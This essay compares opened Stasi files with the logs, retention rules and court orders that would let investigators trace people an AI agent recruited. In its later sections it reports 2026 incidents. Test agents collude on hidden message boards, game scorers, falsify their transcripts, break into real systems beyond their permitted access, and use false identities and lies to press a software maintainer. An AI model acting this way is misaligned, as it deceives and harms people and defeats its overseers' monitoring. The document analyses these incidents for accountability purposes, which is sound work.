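Exposure may have contributed to some suicides. In February 1992 Gerhard Riege, a law professor from Jena who sat in the federal parliament for the successor to East Germany's ruling party, killed himself after his contacts with the Stasi in the 1950s became public. His case shows that contacts more than thirty years old could still end a public career within weeks. There seems to be no reliable count of suicides that followed exposure, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

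The public did not always distinguish between long and short involvement with the Stasi. The East German novelist Christa Wolf began reporting to the Stasi in 1959. It had broken off contact by 1962, and it spied on her from 1968 to 1989. Douglas Selvage, a historian at the Stasi archive, told Matthews that some of the reporting about such people has come to seem unfair.

Files have probably done their greatest and least visible damage within families. One of Hertwig and Ellerbrock's interviewees knew people whose world had collapsed when they read that someone close had spied on them. 24hod.sk's *Otvorenie komunistických archívov v Maďarsku odhaľuje tajomstvá* (2026) reports that a woman in Hungary, in her fifties, found her dead father's name in the new database. She said this shattered her picture of him but might also explain some setbacks in his life that had puzzled her. About 10,000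 people asked the Hungarian archive for more documents in the first week, as many as normally contact it in four years. The government had expected distress and promised telephone helplines and counselling, according to Cotidianul's *Peter Magyar deschide cutia Pandorei comunismului*.

Readers could not yet learn much from the cards, because a card does not show whether the person named ever reported to the secret services. People were nevertheless posting photographs of cards on social media with accusations (LB.ua, *В Угорщині помилково внесли близько 160 людей до списку агентів комуністичних спецслужб*, 2026). The recruitment files due in February cover only about 9,000 of the people named, so most families will still not know why their relative was listed.

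Exposure can also be a relief. A Hungarian film-maker in his seventies, whom 24hod.sk calls József, admitted on social media that he had informed in the 1970s after the secret police intimidated and blackmailed him. He had been ashamed of it for almost half a century and described the publication as a kind of catharsis. Reading one's own file can bring relief too. Roland Jahn, an East German dissident who later headed the Stasi archive, learned from his file that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university and that his lawyer, whom he considered a friend, was an informer. He said knowing this helped him take back the life the Stasi had stolen from him.

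### The register Germany does not have

Hubertus Knabe, a historian who then directed the memorial at the former Stasi prison in Berlin-Hohenschönhausen, thought Germany had been too protective. He told Matthews in 2017 that the country had spent more than a billion euros on the archive and still did not know who had collaborated. He wanted a register of everyone who had.

The present rules leave some recruits undiscovered. A researcher has to propose a topic, such as the Stasi's work in one village church, and can't ask for everything on the local bishop. Selvage came across two former HVA agents in West Germany while researching a KGB disinformation campaign. One was active in local politics, and the other had supplied hundreds of items from the pharmaceutical industry, some possibly useful for biological weapons. He could not name either, because their cases were not closely enough related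 to his topic.

The archive's staff reply that they have to protect privacy and that it isn't their job to hunt for informers. The files are full of details about illnesses, affairs and bugged conversations, mostly those of people who never worked for the Stasi. The archive also gives informers some protection by blacking out details such as their sexual orientation, partly because the Stasi blackmailed many of them into informing.

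These are good reasons for blacking out pages, but they don't settle whether to have a register of informers, which need not mention anyone the informers reported on. The stronger objection to a register is that somebody would have to decide who belongs on it. Some recruits, for example, went to meetings but said only kind things about people. A register would also probably contain mistakes like those in Hungary's database, since the Stasi's indexes cover millions of people.

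A careful register would therefore require staff to check each case file and give the person a chance to respond. If they settled ten cases a day, the roughly 173,000 informers inside East Germany in 1989 alone would take nearly 70 years of 250 working days. Checking only people who hold or seek public office would be much quicker, and Germany already does that for many posts. Knabe could still fairly ask for a way to publish cases like Selvage's local politician, whom a historian has already identified from the files but whose voters may not know this.

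## What records would an AI that recruited people leave, and who could open them?

The Stasi kept an index partly so that officers could find one another's recruits. An AI that ran all its recruits itself might never need such an index, but the companies whose services it used would have records of what it did.

Suppose that over 300 days an AI system has paid or persuaded 30 people to collect parcels, open accounts and photograph buildings, though nobody told it to. The system and its recruits are invented, but the retention rules, court orders and hiring site in the example are real. The system runs on a hosted model, which the developer keeps on its own computers and customers reach over the internet. One customer, a small company, uses the model as an AI agent, software that can work through a task by itself with tools such as a browser or an email account.

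### Where the records would be

| Record | Who has it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The developer | What the system received, wrote and did, and when |
| Account and payment data | The developer | The customer's name, email address and card |
| Memory and working notes | The customer or the developer | Whatever the system saved for later, perhaps including names |
| Messages | Email and messaging companies | What the system and its recruits wrote to each other |
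| Hiring records | The site where the system advertised tasks | The task, the applicants, the person chosen and the payment |
| Recruits' devices | The recruits | Their copies of messages, photographs and receipts |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say a developer should log the instructions the model received, the web pages and other material it read, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and its answers and actions. They also want developers to store times, locations and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, and to record how the AI agent got into each outside service. The agent might have used the customer's password or opened its own account, possibly without the customer knowing.

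The account data could mislead an investigator because they identify only the developer's account holders. If a recruit chats with the system in the developer's own app, the account is his. But if the system emails him, the account belongs to the customer, and the recruit appears in the developer's records only as a name or address in the text.

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless software gives it the earlier text again, so a system that directed recruits for months would need notes. These notes would be the nearest thing to an index of its recruits. They would also appear in the logs, because the model must receive them as text each time it uses them. A complete log from last week could therefore name someone the system recruited a year ago.

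Companies that provide an AI agent's tools can keep logs too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and others, suggests combining logs from several sources to understand how AI agents work together.

RentAHuman, a hiring site like the one in the table, opened in 2026. AI agents use it to hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site pays workers in cryptocurrency after they finish a task (HCAMag, *AI’s latest side hustle*). The platform told JURIST that more than 776,000 people had signed up (*A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026).

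Far fewer people probably work through RentAHuman than the site claims as members. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 members, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. According to the founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the site had 500,000 users and 20,000 dollars in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents a month per user. JURIST notes that an AI agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, so the sponsor is normally a person.

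### Following one recruit

Nora Feld is one of the 30 invented recruits. On 3 March the system offers 40 dollars on a hiring site for collecting a parcel, and she gets the job under the user name "nora_f". If every record survives, an investigator could identify her like this:

1. The developer's log for 3 March shows that the system created task 8841 and chose "nora_f".
2. The hiring site's record of task 8841 gives her email address and the cryptocurrency wallet that received the 40 dollars.
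3. She sold the cryptocurrency through an exchange that checks its customers' identity, so the exchange has her name and home address.
4. Her phone contains messages about the parcel and a photograph of it, taken at the time shown in the log.

The task number connects two sets of records, much as a Stasi registration number did, but it leads the investigator only to a user name on the hiring site. The investigator then has to use the wallet to connect that name to a person. Each step also involves a different company, possibly in a different country, which may demand its own legal order.

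The chain can break at any of these points. The developer may have deleted the log by 2 April. The site may have let Nora register under a false name, and she may have sold the cryptocurrency to a friend for cash. Even if all the records match, her brother might have used her account and collected the parcel himself.

The police might also find Nora first and work in the other direction. Her phone shows the task number, and the site can look up which account created the task and what else that account advertised. If the system used one account for everything, the site's records could lead to all 30 recruits, although Nora has never heard of the other 29. If it opened a new account for each task, the police would need the developer's log to find the others.

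Investigators would also have to be careful about whom they counted as a recruit. Landes mentions a real 40-dollar task on RentAHuman, collecting something from a post office. Thirty people applied for it, but nobody completed it. An investigator who counted every applicant as a recruit would list 30 people who had not done the task.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and others, proposes giving each running AI agent an identifier to make such chains easier to follow. Many services now use OAuth tokens to give software access to a user's account, but a token cannot connect an agent's actions on different services, or connect the agent to the helpers it started for parts of a job.

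*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy of an AI agent its own identifier, even when the copies are identical, and linking it to the people responsible for that copy. These identifiers would help most with systems that aren't concealing anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that someone could steal an identifier. A system recruiting people in secret could also choose services that don't ask for one.

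### How long developers keep their logs

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish how long they keep data. Business customers often use an API, a connection that lets their own software send text to a model and get the answer back. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its guide for API customers, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

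| Service | Normal period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | The user saves the chat |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm; nothing for some approved customers |
| Claude, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as a violation; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
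| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as a violation; nothing for some customers by agreement |

When Anthropic's automatic checks flag a chat, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the resulting score for up to seven. Once the chat was deleted, the score would be like an index card whose case file is gone. It would show that the chat had been flagged, but nobody could read what the user had written.

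The invented system uses an API and recruits one person every ten days. If the developer stopped all deletion on day 300, the developer's logs would cover the last 30 days, which include three recruitments. The other 27 people would appear only if the system had contacted them again that month or reread notes that named them. If the automatic checks had flagged the system's messages early on, the developer might still have the full record.

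Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their text. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' storage for its most capable models on every platform that offered them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected. By then, OpenAI had announced a way to check its frontier models for misuse without keeping customers' text.

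Businesses have good reasons to want their conversations with an AI not to be stored, since their prompts may contain patients' records or details of unreleased products. But a check that stores nothing can only catch what looks suspicious at the time. A request to collect a parcel doesn't look suspicious, and if it later turned out to matter, there would be no record of the conversation to examine.

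### The developer and the police

The developer can read its own logs without asking a court, so it would probably be the first to learn of a network. But it could not open the hiring site's records or Nora's phone. It might also prefer to keep quiet, since Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

Police can seize a recruit's phone or computer, usually with a warrant, and read messages that the developer deleted long ago. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* explains that the app can store some data on the user's Mac, such as chat titles. A title like "Parcel on Thursday" would prove very little, but it would give the police a reason to ask the developer for the conversation.

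They would have to ask quickly. American law lets the police require a provider of electronic communications to preserve its existing records while they apply for a warrant. The requirement lasts 90 days, and they can extend it once. Nora's conversation would be preserved if they made the request in March, but it would probably be gone by the end of April.

### What a court did with ChatGPT's logs

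A copyright case shows how much a court can demand. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of the newspaper's articles to train ChatGPT. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the data of ordinary ChatGPT users and most API customers, including chats they had deleted. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero-retention agreements, whose text OpenAI had never stored. The order came more than sixteen months after the lawsuit began and could not recover what OpenAI had already deleted.

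OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If users in Boston and Berlin had each deleted a chat that June, OpenAI would have had to keep only the Boston chat under this order.

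The same order comes close to what someone trying to identify an AI's recruits would need. The news organisations had listed about 90 web domains. OpenAI searched for accounts associated with them and agreed to keep preserving those accounts' logs, wherever the users were. So a developer can take a domain supplied by an outsider and find the associated accounts and their conversations.

The plaintiffs can see much less. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that they first asked for 120 million logs and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that these logs date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, and that OpenAI removed information that identified the users.

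OpenAI later wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that district judge Sidney Stein rejected this in January 2026. He accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but said that, unlike people whose phones are tapped, they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

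Plaintiffs in a copyright case lose little when users' identities are removed, because they want to know what ChatGPT wrote. An investigator searching for recruits would need the names, addresses and payment details that connect a conversation to a person. Getting them would require a separate order for records that still contained them, and a judge would probably want a reason to suspect particular accounts.

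The court also depends on the company to describe its own records honestly. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed millions of chat histories and misled the court about its ability to search its data (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026), and in August it denied having violated the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November the case was still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

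### What European regulators can ask for

The EU AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, but this rule may not cover the system that recruited Nora. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

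Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A company that sells software for choosing job applicants would have to keep logs. A general assistant that started recruiting people by itself would probably fall outside the rule, because recruiting was not its intended purpose.

Separate rules apply to the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models and impose fines. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these by harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an AI recruiting 30 people to carry parcels might not count as one.

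None of this obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to keep every conversation for a fixed time. Ezell and colleagues cite a draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act, under which developers would report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". If the logs had expired after 30 days, developers might not be able to reconstruct much of that chain.

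### Compared with a Stasi file

A good log would be better evidence than most Stasi files. A Stasi officer wrote his report after the meeting and could embellish what had happened, whereas logging software records each message as the system sends it. If the messages in the developer's log matched those on Nora's phone, it would be much harder to argue, as Stein Viksveen did in the "Lanze" case, that a handler had invented the recruit.

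The log could also clear Nora, because if the system told her that it was a delivery company, the log would contain its exact words. A Stasi card rarely shows what a recruit believed about the people he was helping. Workers on RentAHuman know that AI agents hire people, but they may not know who is behind a particular agent. Someone who gets an email from "Anna in logistics" may not even suspect that he is dealing with software.

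Readers would have to treat the system's statements with more caution. It might have noted that Nora was "committed" when she only wanted 40 dollars, much as Hungarian officers recorded "patriotic grounds" for people they had frightened. Its written reasoning could also be unreliable, since Ezell and colleagues note that such reasoning does not always match how a model reaches its answer.

It might also be hard to tell who the sponsor was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an AI agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted user. If the customer told the system to find couriers, the customer was the sponsor and the system only the handler. An outsider could also have hidden the instruction in an email or a web page that the system read. To find out who gave the instruction, investigators would need everything the system received, including the customer's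 instructions, and not just the messages to recruits.

The lack of an index would matter less than it did in East Berlin, because a developer with complete, searchable logs could compile a list of recruits afterwards. But OpenAI and the newspapers dispute how well a developer can search its logs. A search would miss recruits if the system had used several developers' models, or accounts that nobody had connected with it.

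Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on a private or rented computer, so the company that made it receives no conversations, has no logs to hand over and cannot shut the system down. The computer might contain every message the system sent or none, depending on how its owner had set it up. Nora's phone, the hiring site and the payment would still exist, but investigators would have to start there and find the recruits one at a time.

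### What a shutdown could destroy

Switching off a hosted model does not erase its logs, which the developer normally stores separately. Temporary files, open browser sessions and unsaved notes would disappear first. OpenAI says some unsaved files can expire after 48 hours, even in business versions of ChatGPT.

A frightened customer could destroy the most useful evidence by deleting their account. When a ChatGPT user does this, OpenAI schedules the chats for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. If the developer also deleted the exact version of the model, investigators could no longer rerun a conversation to see how the system would have responded to a different reply.

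A developer that wanted to keep the evidence could shut the system down in this order:

1. Stop it from sending messages, spending money or changing files, but leave its storage as it is.
2. Suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs, memory and notes.
3. Ask the hiring site, email companies and payment services to preserve their records.
4. Delete or retire the system only after checking the copies.

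The first step has to be quick, because a system with access to its notes could delete them in seconds, while the HVA had months to sort and shred its files. If the developer could block that access only by cutting the power, it would have to choose between losing whatever was in temporary memory and leaving the system free to act. Cutting the power would usually be the better choice, because recruits would be waiting for the system's instructions.

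The developer could not preserve the recruits' own copies of the messages. The recruits would notice only that the messages and payments had stopped. As far as Nora knows, she was once paid 40 dollars to collect a parcel, so she has no reason to keep the messages when she next changes her phone.

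## What have opened records of AI agents shown so far?

No published investigation has yet documented an AI running a network of recruited people. Most of the closest cases date from summer 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each opened records of AI agents that had acted against real organisations. OpenAI's records show a network of about 1,200 members, all software. The British records show an AI agent using false identities to press a real person into helping it.

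Nearly all of these AI agents were being tested, and testers normally keep a full transcript of each run, including the reasoning the model wrote out. An AI that recruited people while working for an ordinary customer would probably not appear in those transcripts, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Two investigations of one attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell at first which model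 was behind them.

The AI agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Some of the agents got into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff looked through files the agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the same account.

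The stolen credentials connected the two companies' records. Hugging Face knew what had happened to it but not who was responsible, and OpenAI had the AI agents' logs but had not realised what the agents had done.

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. The AI agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared server since 12 May, when one of them asked for a missing file. An internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert also found the improvised message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

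Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The discovery on 20 July came 69 days after the first message. For most of that time, somebody at OpenAI knew about the messages, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what they meant.

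### A network that recorded itself

OpenAI then let outsiders read the records. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found the board, and between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to trick the software that scored them.

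The AI agents resembled a human network in some ways. They made up their own names, such as PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board. Another agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. The coordinator also appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. The recruiters talked these agents into experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and asked it to "please honor commit".

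However, they had no compartmentalisation, so any AI agent that found the board could read what all the others had posted there. This helped the attack to grow quickly. Of 533 AI agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The lack of compartmentalisation also meant that one copy of the board exposed almost every agent. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's trade-off between working well together and staying hidden seems to apply to software too.

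Nobody had kept a list of members, but OpenAI could make one afterwards. A simple text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can turn its logs into an index once it knows what to search for. OpenAI had first selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, and supplied the larger set only after METR pointed out the gaps.

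METR checked the larger set by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the AI agents that wrote them. It concluded that the AI agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts had small gaps, so METR thinks it could see slightly more than 90 per cent of that activity. Some messages went through other channels.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. That explanation changed after METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face could have used its own records to establish what the agents opened, but it would have had to guess why.

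### Transcripts that the AI agents had altered

The AI agents believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so some tried to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that record a different action from the one the AI agent took. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out having missed better ones. The AI agents had also gained administrator rights over the server by the day before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, because it saw several failed attempts and no successful one.

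This weakens one of the main advantages of a log over a Stasi file, because a log is more reliable only while the AI system cannot interfere with the software that records its actions. If it can, investigators need records that it could not reach, such as Hugging Face's.

The transcripts were also too long for any team of people to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the AI agents in the attack had been running on the same model. This was a little like asking former HVA officers to summarise the HVA's files. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the AI agent it was reading about. One AI agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it an innocent description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary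 did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the model's work but was not confident that it would have caught them.

METR could not question the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR and OpenAI had also agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, which excluded the earlier message boards, attacks on other targets and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the AI agents' reasoning. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

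Vassiliev worked under a similar restriction in Moscow, where the SVR chose the files he saw. But METR could test whether its material was complete and obtain more on request. METR also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the cases METR marks.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. By then it had reached two of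 the three, and neither had noticed anything.

Claude's task in these tests was to break into a fictional company. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software it had published ran on 15 real systems.

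The transcripts also give some idea of what the models believed. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

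Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic promised to release one lightly edited transcript and held back the others for now to protect the organisations. It was also discussing an independent review with METR. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values. That may be right, but so far it is the company's judgement of its own product.

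OpenAI also searched its records after the Hugging Face attack, and on 11 August it found that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June. The website publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records, only to aggregate statistics and internal file names.

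OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the break-in. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the company emailed a public inbox where researchers report security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, told Australia's cyber security service five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

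The Australian public heard about the intrusion on 24 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI says it spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A company should check its facts before it reports a break-in, but Anthropic needed only three days. The Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

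TechRadar notes that the AI agent also wrote files to a government server, and nobody has published their contents. Early reports named three other public bodies whose websites might have been affected. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later said the visits to those sites appeared "entirely normal".

### An AI agent with several identities

The closest known attempt at recruiting a person happened in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July 2026. Staff stopped all runs of the test within about an hour.

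Opened records show that an AI agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When another user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent rewrote the history of its changes and claimed that it had included the code by accident. According to The Record, the agent then arranged more false endorsements and timed them to look independent. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

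If the maintainer had agreed, they would have helped a sponsor without knowing who it was. But that would have been a single favour, which is much less than a network of people who take instructions. The AI agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI tools to run its code. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

On the project's public GitHub page, several people appeared to support the change, but the transcripts showed that one AI agent had written all their comments. An investigator with only the public pages might have searched for accomplices who did not exist, much as a reader of Rosenholz can mistake one of the HVA's false identities for a real person.

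One AI agent also left public notes on GitHub in which it offered to work with others on the same task and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later AI agents found the notes and used the accounts. A Stasi officer who took over a colleague's recruits needed similar information, but he got it from a locked archive.

AISI ran the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a single chain of events, so they don't show how often such behaviour would occur. AISI had also deliberately given the AI agents internet access and switched off some protections, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. AISI cannot yet say when the AI agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

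AISI had published its findings by 5 August, when Willison (2026) discussed the report on his weblog. The institute does not sell the models, so it has less reason than a developer to play down what they did. But it had designed the test and failed to watch it closely enough, so it was partly investigating itself. It also plans a review by METR.

### Who was behind the AI agents?

In an earlier case, people had directed the AI from the start. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing the group's accounts, closing them as it found them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

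The group had told Claude that it was testing security for a legitimate company, which put Claude in much the same position as a recruit whose handler lies about whom he works for. Claude also exaggerated its results, as some handlers did, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries.

Only Anthropic had read the logs, and some security researchers complained that it published too little for others to check. Its account data could show who had used the same accounts or methods, but Anthropic also relied on other evidence to judge that there was a link to the Chinese government.

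A few months later, a security failure let outsiders see directly who owned a large number of AI agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 with its database unprotected. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the gap within days and told the operator, who closed it within hours. According to Wiz, the site claimed 1.5 million AI agents, but the database showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The database also contained private messages and about 35,000 email addresses.

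The site did not check whether an account belonged to an AI agent, so a person with a simple program could have registered thousands. Outsiders could also change posts while the database was open, which makes its contents less reliable as evidence. The owners had signed up their AI agents themselves, so they had not been recruited. But anyone who copied the database could have linked supposedly independent AI agents to one person's email address, which was impossible from the posts alone.

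Without such data, it can be hard to tell even which company an AI agent belongs to. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found a message board that AI agents had set up on a public German wiki. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one AI agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after the site received visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the board and shut the AI agents down.

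This is plausible, since OpenAI's AI agents were improvising message boards elsewhere in the same months. The account names are weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name. The visits are better evidence, but only OpenAI's own logs could settle the matter.

### Delay, completeness and independence

| Case | When the investigators found out | When those affected heard | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
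| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI after 9 days | Hugging Face had already noticed | Hugging Face, from its own records; METR, with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's tests | After about three months for the earliest | 3 days later, for those it could reach | METR, if the review goes ahead |
| Medicare website | OpenAI after 54 days | 30 days later | Australian investigators, from the government's records |
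| AISI's test | After 3 days | Before AISI published | GitHub, for its own site; METR, if the review goes ahead |
| Espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025; Anthropic did not say when it began | During the ten-day investigation | Targets, for their own systems |
| Moltbook | Wiz within days of the launch | The operator on the same day | Anyone who found the gap before it closed |

The longest delays came before anyone searched the records and had little to do with how hard they were to search. Anthropic found the break-ins within a day of starting to look, but the transcripts had gone unsearched for up to three months. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only after the Hugging Face attack led it to review its other tests. Each company found more once it had a reason to search, so unsearched records may contain further cases.

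Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins only because a developer told them. A person who had done a small job for an AI would be even less likely to find out, because they would have no security team and no reason to suspect a problem.

These records were probably more complete than those of an AI working for an ordinary customer. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in 54 days after it happened, and business customers' logs are usually kept for no more than 30 days. The Hugging Face attack is the best documented case because two companies kept separate records of it. Records from a hiring site or a recruit's phone could similarly be used to check a developer's logs.

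The weakest point of these investigations is their independence, because nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI has read their transcripts without permission from the organisation under investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Companies have some good reasons to limit access, since transcripts can contain trade secrets, other people's data and working methods of attack. But METR received the larger set of transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to share it. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to describe a network of 1,200 AI agents from fewer than a quarter of their transcripts.
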